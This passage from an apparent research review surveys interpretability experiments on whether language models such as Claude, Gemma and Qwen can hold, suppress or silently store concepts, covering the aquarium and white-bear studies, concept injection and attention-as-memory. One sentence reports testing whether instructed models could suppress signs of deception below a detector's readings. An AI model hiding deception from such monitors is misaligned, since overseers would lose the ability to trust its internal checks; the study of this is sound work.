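Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write only a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". A second version of the prompt replaced "Think about" with "Don't think about". Both versions contain the word, so its presence alone cannot explain a difference in results.

Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 words from "Tell me about" prompts, as Gurnee and colleagues later did. At every token of the copied sentence, Lindsey then computed the cosine similarity between the activation *h* and the concept vector *v*:

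cos(*h*, *v*) = (*h* · *v*) / (|*h*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The same calculation with the vectors of unrelated words served as a baseline.

About two thirds of the way through the layers of Claude Opus 4.1, the activations represented aquariums strongly when the model was told to think about them. When it was told not to, the strength of the representation was much lower, though still slightly above zero. The strength varied considerably across words and sentences. It also tended to peak at a few tokens instead of staying level, and Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in where the peaks fell.

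Every Claude model in the experiment represented the concept above baseline in the "think" condition, and more strongly than in the "don't think" condition. Most also represented it above baseline in the "don't think" condition. The gap between the two conditions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the final layers. Older and less capable models typically had a larger gap, so the gap does not simply grow with general ability.

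Newer models differed from older ones in the last layer, which determines the next token. In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still above baseline there, which Lindsey compares to a motor impulse, as if the model were about to say the word. In Opus 4.1 it had fallen back to baseline, so it could have had almost no effect on the text, and Lindsey calls such a representation silent. The experiment tests whether a model can control a representation, but not whether it can use one, because nothing in the task depends on aquariums.

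In some prompts, Lindsey promised the model a reward if it thought about the word while writing, and in others threatened punishment. In Opus 4.1, the results were very similar to those for direct instructions. The model may have reacted only to pleasant or unpleasant wording near the word, so Lindsey also tried pairs of statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". Another pair kept the reward and the punishment but made them depend on whether the user thought about aquariums. With these prompts, the gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or disappeared. The model's activity evidently depended on what it was asked to do, and not just on the tone of the prompt.

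*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provided earlier evidence of control. Its models learned from labelled examples in the prompt to shift their own activations along a chosen direction. Lindsey cautions that such examples also indicate what sort of text to write, so the shift may be a by-product of preparing to write it. The aquarium experiment has a similar weakness, although the instruction to write nothing else reduces it.

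### Replications in open-weight models

An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, and added a third prompt that never mentioned the concept. This baseline can show whether "think" strengthens the model's representation of the concept or "don't think" weakens it, which Lindsey's two prompts alone cannot. In Gemma, "think" strengthened the representation, while "don't think" left it close to the baseline.

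Three measures supported this. The first, cosine similarity with a concept vector, was higher under "think" than under the other two conditions on nearly every token, but the difference was small compared with the spread among unrelated words. The second measure used features from a sparse autoencoder. For example, features for blood were active under "think" while the model copied "They watched the sunset from the rooftop". The selected features were almost never active under "don't think". The researcher checked only a few of them by hand and so gave no overall figures for this measure.

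The third measure used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. Another model scored each description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the concept. The average score was 54 under "think", 1.2 under "don't think" and 0.04 when the concept wasn't mentioned. These descriptions often include invented details, but the sentence was the same in all three conditions, so guesses based on it would have raised all three scores. The researcher concludes that the effect is large and that cosine similarity is the crudest of the three measures.

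In 712 of 2,500 "think" trials, Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly, usually because it worked the concept into the text. In the "don't think" trials it failed only four times, each time because the sentence contained the forbidden word. When bread was forbidden, for example, it rewrote "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" as "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". The researcher excluded the inexact copies. In the remaining trials, the concept was strongest at words such as "the" and "of", where the concept word could plausibly have come next. For Gemma, then, holding a concept looks a lot like being ready to say it without saying it. Lindsey likewise suspects that models think about a word using much the same machinery they use to talk about it.

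A second team ran the experiment on 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. Every model represented the concept above baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, the models represented it near baseline, though often slightly above. The gap between the two conditions was somewhat smaller with incentives than with direct instructions, and much smaller with statements that only mentioned the word.

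To compare models of different sizes, the team took each word's gap at the layer where it was largest and divided it by the gap's standard deviation across sentences. They found no clear trend with size in the Qwen or Gemma models, but with only a few models in each family, they could have missed a weak one. The larger gap in older Claude models may therefore be due more to their training than to their ability. In the Tulu models, the gap shrank at both sizes after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

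The silent pattern, in which the concept fades before the last layer, was clearest in the two largest Qwen models and absent from the Tulu models. Lindsey had suggested that capable models become so confident about the next token that it drowns out everything else. The second team found that confidence usually rose before the concept faded. But across words, the depth at which confidence rose poorly predicted the depth at which the concept faded, so why the concept fades remains unclear.

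### Does attention simply tag the concept?

The second team favours a simple explanation, already proposed by Lindsey, that some attention heads attend to earlier text fairly indiscriminately and so carry a trace of "aquariums" to every later position. An instruction to think about aquariums could strengthen this trace by tagging certain tokens as worth attending to.

A tag of this kind could work through the match between queries and keys. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the match score, so a tag that adds δ to one token's score multiplies its weight relative to the untagged tokens by e^δ. A δ of 1.1 would roughly triple this relative weight. An instruction not to think about the word could lower the score in the same way. None of this requires the model to represent and regulate its own states, as metacognition would.

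The team's main evidence is that the effect appears even in models with fewer than a billion parameters, which they think are unlikely to have metacognition. That evidence is indirect, because nobody has yet traced the attention heads involved. Tagging also explains why incentives work, since a promised reward makes a word relevant much as an instruction does. But the tag cannot depend only on positive words nearby, because a reward for the user's thoughts had little effect. It would have to reflect what the model is being asked to do. This takes some understanding of language, which small models also have.

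The tagging explanation, even if it is right, doesn't rule out control. Theories of human working memory give attention a central role in control, and tagging in response to instructions would be one way to select information for a purpose. Tagging does compete with the stronger claim that models watch and steer their own thoughts. Whatever the mechanism, it has limits. In the second team's tests, instructions to suppress the signs of deception did not lower the readings of a detector trained to find them.

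### Three silent tasks

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also tested a more demanding task than thinking about citrus fruits. They asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the painting. At "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", the value of 3², and later "seven", the answer. Neither number appears in the prompt or the copied sentence, so attention cannot have taken them from the prompt's words, though it may have fetched results that the model had worked out while reading the prompt.

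In the third task, Claude had to count the characters in each line of a passage as it read. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens output changed from words such as "lines" and "length" to "forty". The output also included nearby numbers, such as 39, 41 and "fifty", which suggests the count was approximate.

Gurnee and colleagues ran many trials of each kind with Claude models of different sizes. They varied the instruction and used five to eight wordings for each type.

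| Condition | Typical prompt | How often the target ranked first in the fruit and arithmetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | On most trials |
| Mention | Names X without any instruction about it | On most trials, slightly less often than focus |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Much less often than mention, but sometimes |
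| No instruction | Does not name X | Almost never |

Compared with no instruction, the instruction to focus takes the concept from almost never ranking first to ranking first on most trials, but it adds little compared with a mere mention. The comparison with a mention is the fairer test of deliberate control, because the prompt names the concept in both conditions. A person who hears the word "lemon" will probably think of a lemon without trying to.

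The small difference between focus and mention may partly reflect the scoring. A single appearance of the concept at any layer and position counts as a success, so a prompt that makes the concept appear once scores the same as one that keeps it present throughout the sentence. Instructions to focus might make a concept stronger or longer-lasting without changing the score.

The ignore condition gives better evidence of control. Its prompts also name the concept, yet the concept ranks first much less often than after a plain mention, so something about the instruction must suppress it. Tagging is a natural explanation. On this view, if a prompt calls fruit irrelevant, attention is unlikely to return to it and Claude can drop the concept, whereas an emphatic ban makes fruit prominent and harder to drop.

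The line-length task did not follow the same pattern in any condition. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it is harder both to do and to specify. In Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 percent of the top-ranked numbers matched the true length, depending on how the team worded the instruction to focus. A running count would make a good test of control, because the model has to keep updating it throughout the text and cannot get it from a mention in the prompt.

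A task can also bring a concept into the J-space without naming it. In one test, Claude read a passage that led up to an adjective. When asked which word would come next, Claude answered "unacceptable", and the lens never listed "adjective". When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, the lens listed words for adjectives at three positions in the same passage. The team saw similar changes for verb tense, dialect and tone. Neither question contained the word "adjective", so priming by a mention cannot explain why it appeared. But Claude was about to give that word as its answer, so the test shows that a question can control what Claude prepares to report, not that Claude can hold a concept it has no plan to mention.

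The two lines of research found different effects from telling a model not to think about a concept. In Gemma, the instruction left the concept almost as weak as if the prompt had never named it, while in Claude the concept appeared about as often as after a plain mention. The lenient scoring of the J-lens trials probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because even the highest-scoring description in each of Gemma's "don't think" sentences averaged only 10 out of 100, against 91 under "think". The models and instruments also differ, so a fair comparison would need the same prompts and the same lens on both models.

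### White bears

People also find it hard to put a thought aside when asked. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked volunteers not to think of a white bear. According to Scientific American's *What Do Polar Bears and Social Faux Pas Have in Common?*, the volunteers mentioned the bear or reported thinking about it more than once a minute on average. When later asked to think of the bear, they mentioned it much more often than people who had been free to think about it from the start.

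In the experiment, the thought intruded during suppression and rebounded afterwards. Wegner's theory of ironic processes attributes both results to monitoring. To avoid a thought, a person has to watch for it, which keeps it accessible. Distraction makes suppression harder because it weakens the effort to think of something else while the watching continues.

Gurnee and colleagues compare their results to the white-bear effect because a prompt that forbids a concept brings it up more often than a prompt that doesn't mention it. The parallel applies only to the intrusion, and it is weak because simply mentioning the concept did the same. To show that the ban itself backfires, researchers would have to find more of the concept after a ban than after a mention, or a rebound once the ban is lifted.

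Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such an effect with linear probes, mainly in Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B. They compared prompts that mentioned a concept, forbade it or left it out, and discarded replies in which the model broke the ban. At the last token, a forbidden concept was easier to detect than an absent one, especially in the first few layers. At layer 3, the probe's output, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.28 higher for forbidden concepts than for absent ones. This difference shrank in deeper layers, whereas a concept that the prompt merely mentioned remained easy to detect.

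When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged the activations over all tokens, the forbidden concept stood out through nearly the whole model, by as much as 0.63. But that average includes the part of the prompt that names the concept, so the probe may largely have been detecting the ban itself. The result did not depend entirely on the name, because prompts that described the banned concept instead of naming it also raised the readings. Overall, the readings in this model were highest after a mention, lower after a ban, and much lower when the concept was absent.

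The same study offers some evidence about tagging. On average, the model attended slightly less to the words for a concept when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt mentioned it. But some heads, mainly in the middle layers, attended more, so specialised heads might keep track of forbidden concepts. Averaged over all heads, attention to the concept's words did not reliably differ between prompts that banned the concept and prompts that banned something else.

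Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested what models were likely to write. They gave nine open models prompts of the form "Do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and then measured the probability of X as the next token. Their measure of rebound was

Δs(ℓ) = log₂ p(X | ℓ) − average of log₂ p(X) after the longest distractors

where ℓ is the length of the distracting text, ranked from 0 to 1. If the probability of X is 1 in 100 after a short distractor and averages 1 in 400 after the longest ones, Δs is 2 bits. A positive value counts as rebound.

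Most of the models showed rebound right after the instruction. Distractors related to the topic produced the most rebound, and repeating the surrounding text produced the least. The largest instruction-following model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or none. Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads one at a time. Out of more than a thousand heads, 15 to 20 usually accounted for at least 80 percent of the effect. Early layers tended to suppress the forbidden word, while some heads in the middle layers made it more likely.

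These results are weaker evidence of irony than they appear. Any word becomes more likely soon after it has occurred, and the baseline comes from the prompts in which the word is furthest back. The team also compared the ban with a neutral prompt, but that prompt omitted the whole instruction, including the word. Neither comparison separates the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it. A comparison with a prompt that mentions the word neutrally at the same distance would separate them.

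### Monitoring what to avoid

Looking for evidence of monitoring might reveal more than looking for rebound. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) applies Wegner's theory to models that already have an answer and must write reasoning that leads to it. It argues that a model told not to reveal the answer must keep representing it to check each token against it, and that this pulls the reasoning towards the answer. It proposes giving the model a structural plan to follow instead of a ban. Wegner's team had some success with a similar approach. Volunteers who could think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind still thought of the bear, but their later rebound was smaller.

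Gurnee and colleagues tested more directly whether Claude needs to represent a concept to avoid it. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. Claude then had to name either the implied country or a different one. The team used 63 such items on which Claude did well at both tasks, and removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept.

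Removing "France" in the late workspace layers made Claude less likely to say it in either task, as expected if those layers prepare the output. Removing it in the early workspace layers left Claude able to name France, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed not to. Removing another concept of the same type had a much smaller effect. Claude evidently used its early representation of France to avoid saying "France" in this task.

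This supports one part of Wegner's account, that avoiding something requires representing it. It also means that a leftover trace of a forbidden concept may be part of how a model succeeds when the task is to avoid a word. If the model was told not to think about the concept at all, the trace is itself a failure.

### Does Claude register its own failure?

In one trial by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude had to copy the sentence about the painting without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge. The lens showed both "bridge" and "damn" in the J-space.

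The team repeated this with 40 concepts and two versions of the model. The base model had only learned to predict text, while the post-trained model had gone through the further training that turns it into an assistant. Both copied the sentence perfectly every time. Both also failed to suppress the concept, which reached the top five in the lens at some token in nearly every trial. But they differed in what accompanied it:

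| Under the instruction not to think about the concept | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" reached the top five | 93% of trials | 17% of trials |
| "Damn" reached the top five | 82% of trials | 30% of trials |

Neither kind of word appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this pattern as a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model represents an assessment of its own thinking. If so, tagging cannot be the full explanation, because a tag on "bridge" would explain why the bridge comes to mind but not why "damn" does.

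They also point out that they have not shown that the failure causes these words. The instruction alone might do so. "Don't think of a white bear" is a well-known challenge that people are expected to fail, and a model that has learned this could represent failure as soon as it reads the instruction, whether or not it goes on to fail. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because there were hardly any successful suppressions to compare with the failures. Removing the forbidden concept from the activations while the model copies the sentence could help separate them. If "fail" and "damn" disappeared too, they would probably depend on the failure, and if they remained, the instruction would be the likelier cause.

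### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

Besides bringing a word to mind, an instruction might change how the model represents the text it is reading. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude code in JavaScript and asked it to imagine that the code was in Python, another programming language. They also asked it to imagine present-tense sentences in the past tense, nouns as verbs, and lower-case words in capitals. They used 24 examples of each kind.

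While Claude read the text, the researchers measured how strongly the J-lens vector for the imagined property, such as "python", was active. They also used a separate probe for the property itself, which they built from real examples and stripped of the part that lay in the J-space.

The instruction typically raised the name of the property in the J-lens by several standard deviations, but it moved the separate probe by at most about one. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six. Claude had the word "Python" available while the rest of its activity still represented the code as JavaScript, much as a person can imagine a white wall as green while still seeing that it is white.

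Conversely, a sentence that was in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. Claude can therefore represent a property of a text without having the property's name in the J-space, and can have the name there when the text lacks the property.

This fits the idea that instructions mainly control a small, word-like part of the model's activity. It also fits tagging, since attention could carry the word "Python" from the instruction without changing how the model reads the code. But the probe came from real examples and may mostly respond to features of the text that no instruction could alter, such as the layout of Python code. Claude could also represent imagined Python along a different direction outside the J-space, which a probe for real Python would miss. The aquarium experiment does not rule out such a representation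 either. Its concept vectors came from whole activations, and such vectors lie mostly outside the J-space. Lindsey's instructions changed how closely the activations matched these vectors, but the measurement does not show how much of that change was inside the J-space.

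## Is a held concept kept active, or retrieved again at each word?

Suppose a prompt tells a model to think about citrus fruits, and the J-lens then shows "orange" at fifty successive tokens of a text about a painting. The model may have kept the concept active throughout, much as a person silently repeats a phone number to remember it. But the instruction is still in the prompt, and attention can return to it at every token, so the model may instead have retrieved the concept fifty times without keeping it active in between.

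The evidence so far suggests that transformers mostly retrieve a held concept again at each word. They also pass some information from one position to later ones, and in some tasks the answer depends on it. The most direct test would be to block the model's access to the instruction halfway through the text, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### How attention can imitate a lasting memory

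Take an attention head that is updating the position of some copied word and can attend to only two earlier tokens, "citrus" in the instruction and an unrelated word. The query matches the key of "citrus" with a score of 4 and the other key with a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, which are about 54.6 and 1:

a(citrus) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 1) ≈ 0.98

a(other) = 1 / (54.6 + 1) ≈ 0.02

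The head's output is therefore almost entirely the value stored for "citrus". The key and value for "citrus" never change, so if the next word produces a similar query, the head adds nearly the same output again. The concept is then about equally strong at both words, although nothing has passed between them.

Weak retrieval can also look like forgetting. If the text contains a hundred unrelated tokens that each score 0, the weight on "citrus" falls to 54.6 / 154.6, or about 0.35. The score for "citrus" would have to rise to about 8.6 to bring the weight back to 0.98. A concept that weakens over a long text may therefore be receiving a smaller share of attention rather than decaying.

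Maintenance in a transformer would work more like a relay, in which attention at each word takes the concept from the previous word instead of from the instruction. Each handover moves the concept up by at least one layer, so the number of layers limits the length of the relay. In a model with 60 layers, a concept that first appears after layer 20 can go through at most 40 handovers, too few for a strict word-to-word relay to span a long text. Attention can extend the relay by reaching back over many words at once, but each step then looks like retrieval from storage.

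For a transformer, the question is largely whether attention retrieves the concept from the instruction or from activity the model has computed since, at words unrelated to fruit. A model that relies on the later activity is doing something closer to what people do when they remember a number after the screen has gone blank.

### Attention as silent storage

A simplified version called linear attention makes it easier to see how attention resembles a memory. It leaves out the exponentials and weights each stored value by the plain dot product of its key with the query. The sum can then be rearranged:

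output(*t*) = Σ (key(*s*) · query(*t*)) value(*s*) = M(*t*) query(*t*)

M(*t*) = Σ value(*s*) key(*s*)ᵀ

Each term value(*s*) key(*s*)ᵀ is an outer product, a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number of the value times the *j*-th number of the key. Adding up these tables gives a table M that stores all the pairs. Suppose "citrus" has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 1), and another word has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 3). The rows of M are then (2, 0) and (1, 3). Multiplying M by the query (1, 0) gives (2, 1), the value for "citrus".

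The entries of M behave like the strengths of connections between two groups of neurons. Storing a pair strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together, and no neuron has to keep firing afterwards. A suitable cue then brings the stored pattern back. This is close to activity-silent memory. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points to this mathematical relationship, and argues that because of attention, a model's workspace doesn't need to keep its contents active from word to word.

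The resemblance is closer for linear attention than for standard attention. M has a fixed size, so similar keys interfere. If the other word's key were (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) would return (2, 2.8), a blend of the two values. Standard attention blends values less because it stores every pair separately and its exponential gives extra weight to the best match.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined how models find the right item among several groups of related items in a prompt. Models use both a group's position in the list and other information that links the items, but retrieval by position becomes unreliable for groups in the middle of a long list. A held concept could therefore drop out at some words because attention failed to retrieve it, even though its stored copy remained intact.

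Gurnee and colleagues expect the contents of a model's workspace to change more abruptly from one word to the next than a person's do, because a model can drop a concept and retrieve it later. The aquarium experiment fits this expectation, since the concept's signal peaked at a few tokens instead of staying level. But in some recordings from monkeys, information about a remembered location also switched on and off, so an uneven signal is only weak evidence against a concept being kept active.

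### Recurring words and injected concepts

The J-lens tends to rank the same words highest at nearby positions. This would happen whether the model kept a concept active or retrieved it again at each word. A simpler possible explanation is that neighbouring words tend to concern the same subject and independently lead the model to the same concept.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues separates the concept from the text. The team told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it detected, if anything. They then began Claude's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, and looked at which word Claude would supply. When no thought had been implanted, the most likely word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" while Claude was reading the user's message, at the comma after "If so". This suggested that Claude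 might partly base its answer on what had been in the J-space earlier.

To test this, the team added the J-lens vector for a single concept, such as lightning, to the activations on the user's message. Across 100 concepts, Claude reported the injected one in most trials. It wrote "lightning" only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. When the team instead injected the part of an ordinary concept vector that lies outside the J-space, Claude seldom reported the concept, even at several times the strength.

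Claude cannot have retrieved lightning from the words of the prompt, because none of them named it. The concept must have come from activity at the user's message, which attention could read later through the key-value cache. This looks much like silent storage, because the concept had no visible effect on the first part of the reply and returned when the task required it, like the uncued items in the brain-scan experiment by Rose and colleagues.

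The result does not rule out a relay, because the concept could have passed through activity at the words in between without changing those words. The researchers also inserted the concept themselves, so the experiment is better evidence of how Claude can use a stored concept than of how it comes to store one. The "elephant" case suggests that Claude can also use a stored concept that arises by itself, but it is a single example.

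### The heads that carry concepts between positions

If the J-space at one position depends on earlier positions, some attention heads must copy the content across. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such heads in the model's weights. They passed each J-lens vector through the part of a head that determines what it copies once the source position is set. They then selected the 1 percent of heads in the workspace layers that best combined a strong output with preservation of the concept, meaning that the output for "orange" pointed more towards "orange" than towards other words. Most of these heads were in the first half of the workspace layers.

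They then set the output of these heads to zero at every position. As a control, they did this to the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer.

| Measure | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| How often Claude reported an injected concept (0.54 with all heads intact) | 0.09 | No decline |
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
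| Share of positions where the most likely next word changed | 5% | 2% |

Reports of injected concepts depended heavily on the relay heads, while ordinary next-word prediction hardly did. This is good evidence that Claude has a mechanism for moving word-like concepts from one position to another. But two thirds (0.67) of the leading J-lens words remained even at the most affected layers, so much of the J-space must come from processing at the position itself or arrive through other heads.

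However, the ablation does not distinguish maintenance from retrieval. These heads copy a concept from wherever they attend, so removing them prevents "orange" from being copied from either the instruction or the previous word. Recording where the heads attend while Claude copies the sentence about the painting would help. If they mostly attend to "citrus", Claude is retrieving the concept, and if they mostly attend to recently copied words, it is passing the concept along from word to word.

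In the model's weights, J-lens vectors align strongly with the parts of attention that determine what information moves between positions, and less strongly with the queries and keys, which determine which positions are attended to. So if an instruction works by tagging "citrus" as worth attending to, the tag may lie largely outside the J-space, where the J-lens would miss it.

### What a model remembers about earlier characters

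A probe may find information about an earlier subject at a later word even if the model answers questions by going back to the earlier text. Bogdan and Lindsey (*Slot Machines*, 2026) found both in experiments that mainly used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character implying one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. At the end of each sentence, they used a probe to predict the trait of every character described so far.

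The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and did well on the character just before. It did worse on characters further back, except for the first one in the list, whose trait remained readable deep into the passage. The model used largely unrelated directions for "the current character is brave" and "the previous character was brave", which would help it avoid attributing one character's trait to the next. Information about a character therefore lasts beyond the sentences that describe them.

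Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the later copy. They gave it short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and replaced the activations at certain words with those from a list with different traits or names.

| Question | Changing activations at Alice's words | Changing activations at Bob's words |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Changed the answer | Almost no effect |
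| What is the tall character called? | Changed the answer | Almost no effect |
| Who came after Alice? | Changed the answer | Also shifted the answer |

The activations at Bob's words contained a copy of Alice's trait, but the model went back to Alice's own words instead of using that copy to say whether anyone was tall. The copy did affect its answers about how two neighbours were related. In another test, steering Bob's activations as if the previous character had been the opposite of cool made the model more likely to report a conflict between neighbours.

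The same may be true of held concepts. To find out whether Claude uses the "orange" that a detector finds at the word "wall", an experimenter would have to change the concept only at that word, leave the instruction untouched, and see whether the change had any effect.

The newest models may make more use of what they carry forward. Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which encourage a model to represent two facts at the single word "food". Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance when asked who did what. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both among the strongest models at the time, mostly succeeded. Nearly all the models did well when each fact had its own sentence.

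Models also seem to rely on retrieval when facts change over the course of a text. A story might put a key in a drawer, move it to a coat and then move the coat. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that, in the task it tested at least, models collect the relevant facts at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating the situation after each sentence.

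### Do emotion concepts last?

Emotions make a useful test because a character's mood normally lasts longer than a sentence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used stories about characters with 171 different emotions to compute concept vectors for those emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vectors track which emotion is relevant to the text, and the researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

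The representations were mainly local. In each of 16 short texts, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. At a word such as "her" that referred back to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in the later ones, while the other person's stayed weak. The model apparently retrieved the emotion when the person was mentioned again.

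Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a representation of a character's emotion that stays active. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They conclude that if the model has a lasting record of a character's emotion, it may be in a form that a linear probe misses, or in the keys and values, from which attention can recall it.

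Some emotional context does persist, though. In two versions of a prompt, a user said that things had been either "really hard" or "really good" in their marriage, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the happiness vector stayed more active in the "good" version throughout the description, although the difference was small for much of it. The difference grew again at the colon just before Claude's reply. Repeated retrieval could also produce this pattern, because the model could still attend to the words "hard" and "good".

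That colon may work as a short-term store. Across eight prompts, emotion readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average readings over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Claude seems to settle on a tone before it starts writing and then keep to it. But the correlation does not establish that Claude retrieves the tone from the colon when writing later words, since it could work out the same tone again from the user's message.

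### Computing ahead for later words

Research on whether models prepare for later words began with the simpler question of whether the activation at one token contains information about tokens beyond the next. Methods such as the future lens tried to read those tokens from the activation. Even when this works, it doesn't show whether the model computed the information to help predict a later word, or computed it for the next word and it happened to be useful later as well.

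More recent experiments change the held information and observe the effect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," and asked for a rhyming second line. At the start of that line, the J-lens showed "fight", and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced the held "fight" with "light", Claude wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". The planned rhyme was already affecting the choice of an earlier word.

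This shows that Claude used the plan before writing it down, but it doesn't show how the plan lasted. The team applied the swap at every position, so it would have worked whether Claude carried "fight" along the line or used the first line to find the rhyme again at each word.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traced the route more closely in models that process both pictures and text. In one task, the model had to work out which panel of a picture to use and have that information available at a colon later in the text. The word for a shape supplied a pointer to the panel. When the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to that word, only about 25 percent of the answers stayed the same, compared with about 91 percent when they blocked only the tokens between the word and the colon. Direct retrieval was nearly enough by itself, although the researchers concluded that the pointer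 also reached the colon through the tokens in between.

Computation at one position can also use intermediate results from earlier positions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied filler tokens, which carry no information but can improve a model's answers by giving it more positions at which to compute. In a counting task without worked examples, stopping the filler tokens from attending to one another reduced accuracy more than stopping them from attending to the question. This is some of the best evidence for something like maintenance, since intermediate results seem to have passed between the filler tokens. But the result did not hold for every task. In a task with random numbers and ten worked examples, accuracy fell most when the filler tokens could not attend to the examples.

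Models do prepare information that later words use, but researchers still dispute how it reaches those words. One task can rely mostly on direct retrieval, while another depends more on information accumulated over the words in between.

### What would happen if the instruction disappeared?

The same method could settle the matter for held concepts. A researcher would let Claude copy the first half of a long sentence while thinking about citrus fruits, and then block attention to the instruction for the second half. To do this, the researcher sets the attention scores for the instruction's tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The sentence to be copied stays available. The accounts then make different predictions about "orange" in the second half:

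| Where attention finds the concept | Just after the block | Many words later |
|---|---|---|
| In the instruction, at every word | "Orange" disappears | It stays absent |
| In any earlier word where the model represented it | It remains, perhaps more weakly | It can still remain, because the first half of the copy is still in the cache |
| Only in the word just before | It remains | It disappears once the relay runs out of layers |

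No published experiment appears to have done this with a held concept, but several come close and suggest how to do it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) stopped the final token of a prompt from attending to a question about a picture. The model still answered because tokens after the question had already absorbed its content, though the answer could change. Similarly, the tokens between the instruction and the start of the copy may contain the concept of citrus fruits, so the researcher would have to block attention to them too. The instruction should also come after the sentence to be copied. Tokens can't attend to later text, so the model's representation of the original sentence could then contain no trace of fruit.

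*CASE* (2026) states the logic precisely for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If no answer token can attend to the instruction in any layer or head, the instruction can affect the answer only through what the model stored while reasoning and through the answer tokens it has already written. In the copying task, the written words are unrelated to fruit, so any trace of "orange" that remains when attention to the instruction is completely blocked must come from stored activity.

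Two other designs address practical problems with blocking attention. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, blocked attention to the instruction text while the model generated actions. It blocked several neighbouring layers at once because information can get around a block in a single layer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) cut a model's responses off from an earlier cue not to reason at length. The model read recorded responses instead of writing new ones, so the block could not change the text. A copying experiment would need the same precaution, because a block that disrupted the copying could change the J-lens results for reasons unrelated to memory.

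If "orange" disappeared immediately, Claude would be relying on its prompt much as a person relies on a note that stays in view, and the copying task would be poor evidence of working memory. If the concept survived, it would meet the test of availability without external prompting, at least for as long as it lasted. It might be in silent storage for most of that time, but this would not count against it, since people seem to store some items this way too.

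The silent calculation, 3² − 2, would make an even better test. The J-lens showed "nine" before "seven", but this does not establish that Claude was doing the calculation at the copied word, because fetching finished results layer by layer could produce the same order. If Claude redoes the calculation at every word, both numbers should disappear once it loses access to the problem. If "seven" remains and "nine" does not, Claude has kept the answer without recalculating it.

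## Can a model choose something silently and stick to the choice?

A model asked to think about citrus fruits can look back at the word "citrus" in its prompt. But if the prompt is only "Think of a number between 1 and 10, but don't tell me", the model has no chosen number to look back at. It would have to pick one and keep it available without writing it down, which would be a clearer case of working memory.

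A silent choice is also harder to prove. Suppose a model says it has a number in mind and then answers "No" to "Is it 4?" Most people with a number in mind would give the same answer, and so would a program that had chosen nothing. Every answer in a game can be plausible on its own even if the model never settled on a number.

In guessing games, ordinary chat models mostly behave as if they had made no choice. Many do much better when they can write the choice down privately and read it later.

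### Ten answers that must add up to one

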